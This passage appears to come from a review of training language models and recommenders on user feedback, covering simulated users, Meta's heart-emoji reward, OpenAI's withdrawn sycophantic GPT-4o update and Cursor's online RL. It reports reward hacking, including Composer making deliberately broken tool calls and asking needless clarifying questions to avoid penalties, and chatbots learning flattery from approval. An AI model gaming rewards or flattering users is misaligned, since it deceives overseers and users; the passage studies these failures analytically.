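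Even a user model that correctly predicts how tastes will change doesn't solve this problem, because the designer still has to decide whether to count the preferences the user had at the start or those the recommender produced. Williams and colleagues cite recommender studies by Carroll and colleagues (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in which maximising user feedback created an incentive to influence users in harmful ways.

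### How well language models stand in for people

Most designers who train assistants on simulated conversations now use a language model to simulate the user. Until recently, they had little evidence of how well these models imitated real users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of the two in interactive settings were still scarce.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models simulating users on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an assistant uses software tools to help a user. The simulated users gave consistently more positive feedback than the people, and more capable models were not necessarily more realistic users. An assistant that learns from such feedback will receive too little negative feedback when it annoys someone.

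Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how the choice of simulated user affects training. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two other language models, which were given the user's goal, scored each conversation, so the reward did not depend on the simulated user's approval.

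The team then paired each assistant with simulated users it had not met. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned user based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

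The two trained assistants look equally good when tested only on the role-player, but they differ with the other simulated users, and the gap widened as conversations went on. Role-players tend to be cooperative and write clear, orderly messages, so an assistant trained with one gets little practice with vague requests or missing information.

In a test with real users, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulated user to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player. The judges and the training algorithm were the same for both trained assistants, so the simulated user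 must have caused the difference.

Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user ranked the two trained assistants correctly, but the results were still too optimistic. With this third simulated user, the judges scored the assistant trained with the role-player 12 points above the untrained one, yet people noticed no benefit. The judges may have overrated the assistant, or the gain may have come from tasks other than writing, the only task participants did.

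Making the role-player more realistic, by giving it a real opening message or a personality such as impatience, raised the assistant's win rate over the untrained version from 55% to 61% on WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests. Replacing the role-player with a stronger 32-billion-parameter model brought no significant additional gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate from 68% to 75%. Training the simulated user on real conversations therefore seems to matter more than its general ability. The benchmark may slightly overstate the benefit of fine-tuned users because its requests come from the same source as their training data, but the study with people does not have that bias.

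Every simulated user in these experiments stayed fixed while the assistant changed. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulated user has to remain realistic as the assistant's behaviour shifts, a problem that frozen reward models also face. They suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and keeping them short, so that errors have less time to build up, or repeatedly retraining the simulated user. Retraining would require new conversations between people and the latest assistant, an expense that simulation was meant to avoid.

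## Results from live users

People can adapt to a policy in ways that a recording can't, so a live test may rank policies differently from a simulation. Wu and colleagues tested their accompaniment models with recorded melodies, a simulated melody player and 12 experienced musicians. A model trained only by maximum likelihood had by far the worst harmony with the recordings and the best with the simulated player. With the musicians, it was slightly behind the others.

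### Twelve musicians

The policy must choose each chord without knowing which melody note will accompany it. Wu and colleagues first trained it on composed songs, which rarely contain mistakes, so it had little practice at recovering from a wrong guess. Reinforcement learning gave it that practice. But when the reward came mainly from frozen models that scored how well the chords fit the melody, the policy collapsed to a few simple chords.

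The team added a discriminator to prevent this. After a warm-up of 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0. With the reward −log(1 − D), that corresponds to a D of about 0.63, meaning the discriminator rated the policy's chords as more likely composed than generated. This rule guards against saturation and keeps the reward fixed while the policy catches up. The discriminator received 40 updates during the warm-up and 27 during the remaining 800 policy updates, or about one for every 30. Training after the warm-up therefore resembled a series of short runs against a frozen reward model.

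The table gives harmony first, then variety. Harmony is the share of melody time in which the note belongs to the chord, and variety is measured by the Vendi Score. Variety scores are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Recorded melodies | Simulated player | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 0.368, 29.5 | 0.650, 18.1 | 0.448, 12.5 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier model without a discriminator | 0.484, 21.0 | 0.626, 7.5 | 0.462, 9.8 |
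| New model without its discriminator | 0.476, 20.8 | 0.540, 5.7 | – |
| New model | 0.497, 26.6 | 0.648, 12.9 | 0.467, 11.8 |

The discriminator's clearest effect was on variety. Over three random seeds with recorded melodies, it raised the average Vendi Score from 20.9 to 25.5, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5. Harmony rose from 0.477 to 0.497, a gain only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 0.017 with the discriminator.

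Wu and colleagues attribute the maximum-likelihood model's success with the simulated player to that player's training, which taught it to accommodate its partner. Musicians may also have accommodated the model to some extent, since they could change their melody when a chord didn't fit. That would help explain why the new model's lead in harmony over the maximum-likelihood model was 0.129 with recordings but only 0.019 with musicians.

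Each musician played with three unnamed models, on tasks lasting one or two minutes, and rated them from 1 to 5. The new model had the highest average on all three questions. It scored significantly higher than ReaLchords on speed of adaptation and on the player's sense of control. The musicians never played with the version that lacked only the discriminator. ReaLchords also lacked the entropy bonus and was trained on one collection of songs instead of three, so the evidence that the discriminator made the difference comes from the simulations.

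Training still required hand-written rules alongside the discriminator. When the team removed the rule-based penalties, the policy exploited the remaining rewards by producing malformed chord sequences. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase variety.

### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis from its users, whereas the musicians only judged a model after it was trained. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users coming back. When the share of the chatbot's replies that a new user marked with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. These are correlations,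 and ten percentage points is a huge difference when only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart.

The classifier, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, predicted from up to ten turns of conversation whether the latest reply would get a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored a randomly chosen reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. The team also used it to compare ten chat models that Meta had already tested on users, none of which had been optimised directly for hearts. The models' average scores on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had measured in how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues concluded that the classifier could help decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

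They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted probability of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
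| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts, over a baseline of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval assumes that prompts are independent, but one user can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The evidence for the 28% gain is much stronger.

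Han and colleagues report falls in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. If the score keeps the scale of its training loss, a difference of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time.

The classifier still predicted hearts after the chatbot was trained on it. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts actually rose by 9.7% and 28%, so it overestimated both increases but put them in the right order. The larger problem was that more hearts no longer went with more helpfulness. The ten earlier models differed in many ways, and a model that users liked more may also have been better in other respects. Training for hearts favours whatever earns them, including a cheerful tone and an affectionate goodbye. A perfect predictor of hearts would have rewarded the same things,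 so reward noise can't explain this failure.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If that ratio held, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the rate of hearts by about 2%. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more positive tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

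Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Fewer questions could shorten conversations, which would raise the measured rate because the test counted hearts per prompt and users often give a heart as a conversation ends. For example, if one conversation in 100 ends with a heart, shortening conversations from ten replies to eight raises the rate from 0.1% to 0.125%, a 25% increase with no additional hearts. Counting hearts per user would distinguish this effect from greater satisfaction.

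Reducing the weight on hearts limited the problem. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should still allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

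Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.40 more than a flattering one on the main reward, and each of three changes favours flattery by 0.15. The honest answer still leads by 0.25 with any one change and by 0.10 with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05.

OpenAI's tests had several chances to catch the problem:

- Offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
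- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users in an A/B test had responded well. But a test based on approval can't detect flattery if people like being flattered. The test measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it provided little independent evidence.

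The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results are good.

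The account gives no weights for the rewards, no A/B figures and no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. It is good evidence that the tests failed, but it offers only OpenAI's early assessment of the role the thumbs data played. That explanation is plausible given Meta's results and the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots learned harmful behaviour from simulated approval.

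Live use can also expose flaws in a reward that isn't based on user ratings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for its optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward was higher for answers containing either word. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

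The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found creature words in the data it used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. Reusing a model's answers as training data can preserve the effect of a bad reward after the reward is gone. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 but removed the reward only after launching GPT-5.4 the following March, by which time GPT-5.5 was already in training. The flattery took only days to detect because it affected users directly, whereas the odd metaphors took longer because each one looked harmless on its own.

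### User signals without a reward model

Designers can also skip the reward model and calculate the reward directly from users' behaviour. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou compared the two approaches in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), using a recommender that generates a code identifying the next video, much as a language model generates words.

The direct reward depends mainly on how long someone watches. People watch long videos for more time, so the team compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If the user watched 18 of 20 similar videos for no longer than this one, the score is 0.9. Viewings with scores in the top quarter of each training batch get a reward of 1, those with a "dislike" get −1, and all others get 0.

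The team tested this reward, a learned reward model, and a mixture of the two on live users. The table shows changes relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1.

| Measure | Reward model | User signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the main app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Time in the Lite app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Likes, main app | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments, main app | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
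| Forwards, main app | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

OneRec-V1 also used a reward model, so the first column mostly measures the benefit of a new network design. Switching to user signals increased the gain in time spent by only 0.03 percentage points in the main app and 0.05 in the Lite app. Those differences are too small to trust, because results for the same user-signal setup varied by more than that between tests. In another test of that setup, the gains were 0.227% and 0.353%.

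The team prefers user signals for two reasons. First, a reward model can score videos that nobody has watched, but generating and scoring them took so much computing that the team could do it for only 1% of users. Second, the team argues that a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, while user signals reflect real preferences. The results do not show such exploitation. The reward model, which combined several goals, produced far more likes and comments, while the watching-time reward produced slightly more time in the app. The team expected this difference because of how it defined each reward.

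Reward hacking can still occur without a reward model. Watching time is a substitute for satisfaction, and a policy can raise it with videos that hold people's attention but leave them no happier. However, removing the reward model eliminates prediction error as a cause of failure, because watching time no longer has to be predicted.

The source of the data had a clearer effect. When the team trained only on users' reactions to recommendations from the older pipeline, comments in the main app fell by 5.0% and video views by 0.9%. When it included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, comments rose by 6.4% and views by 0.7%, with about the same number of training examples. This fits the results for reward models updated on the policy's latest answers.

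Disliked videos made training on user signals unstable, even though no reward model was involved. Let π be the policy's probability of recommending such a video. An ordinary policy gradient lowers the video's logit with a force of 1 − π, which is close to 1 when the video is already very unlikely, so the logit can keep falling long after there is any benefit. PPO's clipping does not help with videos from the older pipeline. Their original probabilities are unknown, so the team substitutes the current probability, which fixes PPO's probability ratio at 1, so clipping never takes effect. The team's remedy, GBPO, reduces the force to about π, which makes it about a thousandth as strong at a probability of 0.001. The team reports much more stable gradients with GBPO.

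The final version used only user signals, to keep the system simpler. In a one-week test, it increased time in the two apps by 0.467% and 0.741%. But when the recommender handled all the requests in a separate test group, views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the Lite app. The team measured these views, but the reward did not include them. The reward may have contributed to the decline, because users who are shown few new videos can't generate the signals that would promote them, but the comparison with OneRec-V1 doesn't isolate its effect.

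*PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications about videos. Its designers decided against training on clicks. Celebrity names and specific numbers attract clicks, and the designers feared that reinforcement learning would train the system to invent them. They used a reward model only to choose among notifications from a fine-tuned model. This limits how far optimisation can go, because the reward model can pick an exaggerated notification but doesn't train the fine-tuned model to produce more of them.

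### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its models on user behaviour within hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

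0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy should stay silent whenever p is below 25%. To keep the training data current, Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

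Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In an A/B test, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The team also describes two cases of reward hacking.

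Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Its developers had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. At a 30% chance of success, trying has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call effectively earns 0. The simulated robots that learned to fall over had the same incentive. The developers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

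In the other case, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have fallen sharply if the team hadn't noticed the trend while monitoring the system and changed the reward. A coding assistant should sometimes ask a question, just as the suggestion model should sometimes make no suggestion, so the designers had to reduce the incentive to ask questions without preventing them altogether.

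Both exploits came from rules for converting behaviour into rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in simulations, because people who need working code will notice when they don't get it. That is probably true of broken tool calls, but it is less true of flattery, which users may enjoy, or of a hidden bug in code that appears to work.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's coding assistant learns from users without a reward. The system records the code that a programmer finally leaves in place after a suggestion. A language model trims this code to a suitable length, and another check filters out bad examples. The assistant then learns to produce the remaining code through ordinary supervised training. Corrections are more informative than rejections because they show what the programmer wanted, not only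 that the suggestion was wrong.

The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months, while the team kept improving the process. Cursor's results show that a model can raise this rate by making fewer suggestions, although Dong and colleagues consider the measure impossible to game. Tencent also trains its model to sometimes make no suggestion. But the share of users' code written by the assistant rose too, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so making fewer suggestions can't explain the whole improvement. The before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out the effects of other changes during those months. The team also warns that a programmer's final code may be a quick workaround.

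### How much live results can establish

A/B tests have an advantage over every simulation because they assign users at random. If enough users see each version and one receives more hearts, the model caused the difference, regardless of what the designers believed about user behaviour. It is harder to tell from hearts, watching time or accepted edits whether people are better off.

When feedback is voluntary, some users influence the results much more than others. Suppose all users receive the same number of replies, and a tenth of them give hearts to 0.55% of replies while the rest give hearts to 0.05%, for an average of 0.1%. That tenth gives 55% of the hearts. If a new model earns 50% more hearts from them and 10% fewer from everyone else, the total rises by 23%, even though 90% of users are less inclined to give one. Meta's gains were largest in emotional conversations, so an average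 could hide a difference like this. Watch time and accepted edits avoid this particular bias because the system records them for everyone.

Most of the measurements also cover a short period. Composer's users respond within an hour, but a bug may surface months later. Kuaishou's main test lasted a week, too short to show whether a narrower choice of videos eventually bores people. Meta counted hearts in its test, which doesn't show whether more users returned. Keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for several months would help answer such questions but delay improvements for that group.

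Companies also decide which results to publish. Meta removed the numbers from its plot of the ten earlier models. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error for Composer, and Kuaishou reports differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point without the margins of error needed to judge them. Most failures that became public were visible to users or already fixed.

Live tests provide even less evidence about unstable training. Companies normally release a version that has passed internal tests, so users never encounter models from the runs that collapsed. Among the teams that tested on people, Wu and colleagues published results for three training seeds, but they compared the seeds in simulation. Meta, OpenAI, Kuaishou and Cursor do not say in their reports how many training runs failed before the one that produced the released version.
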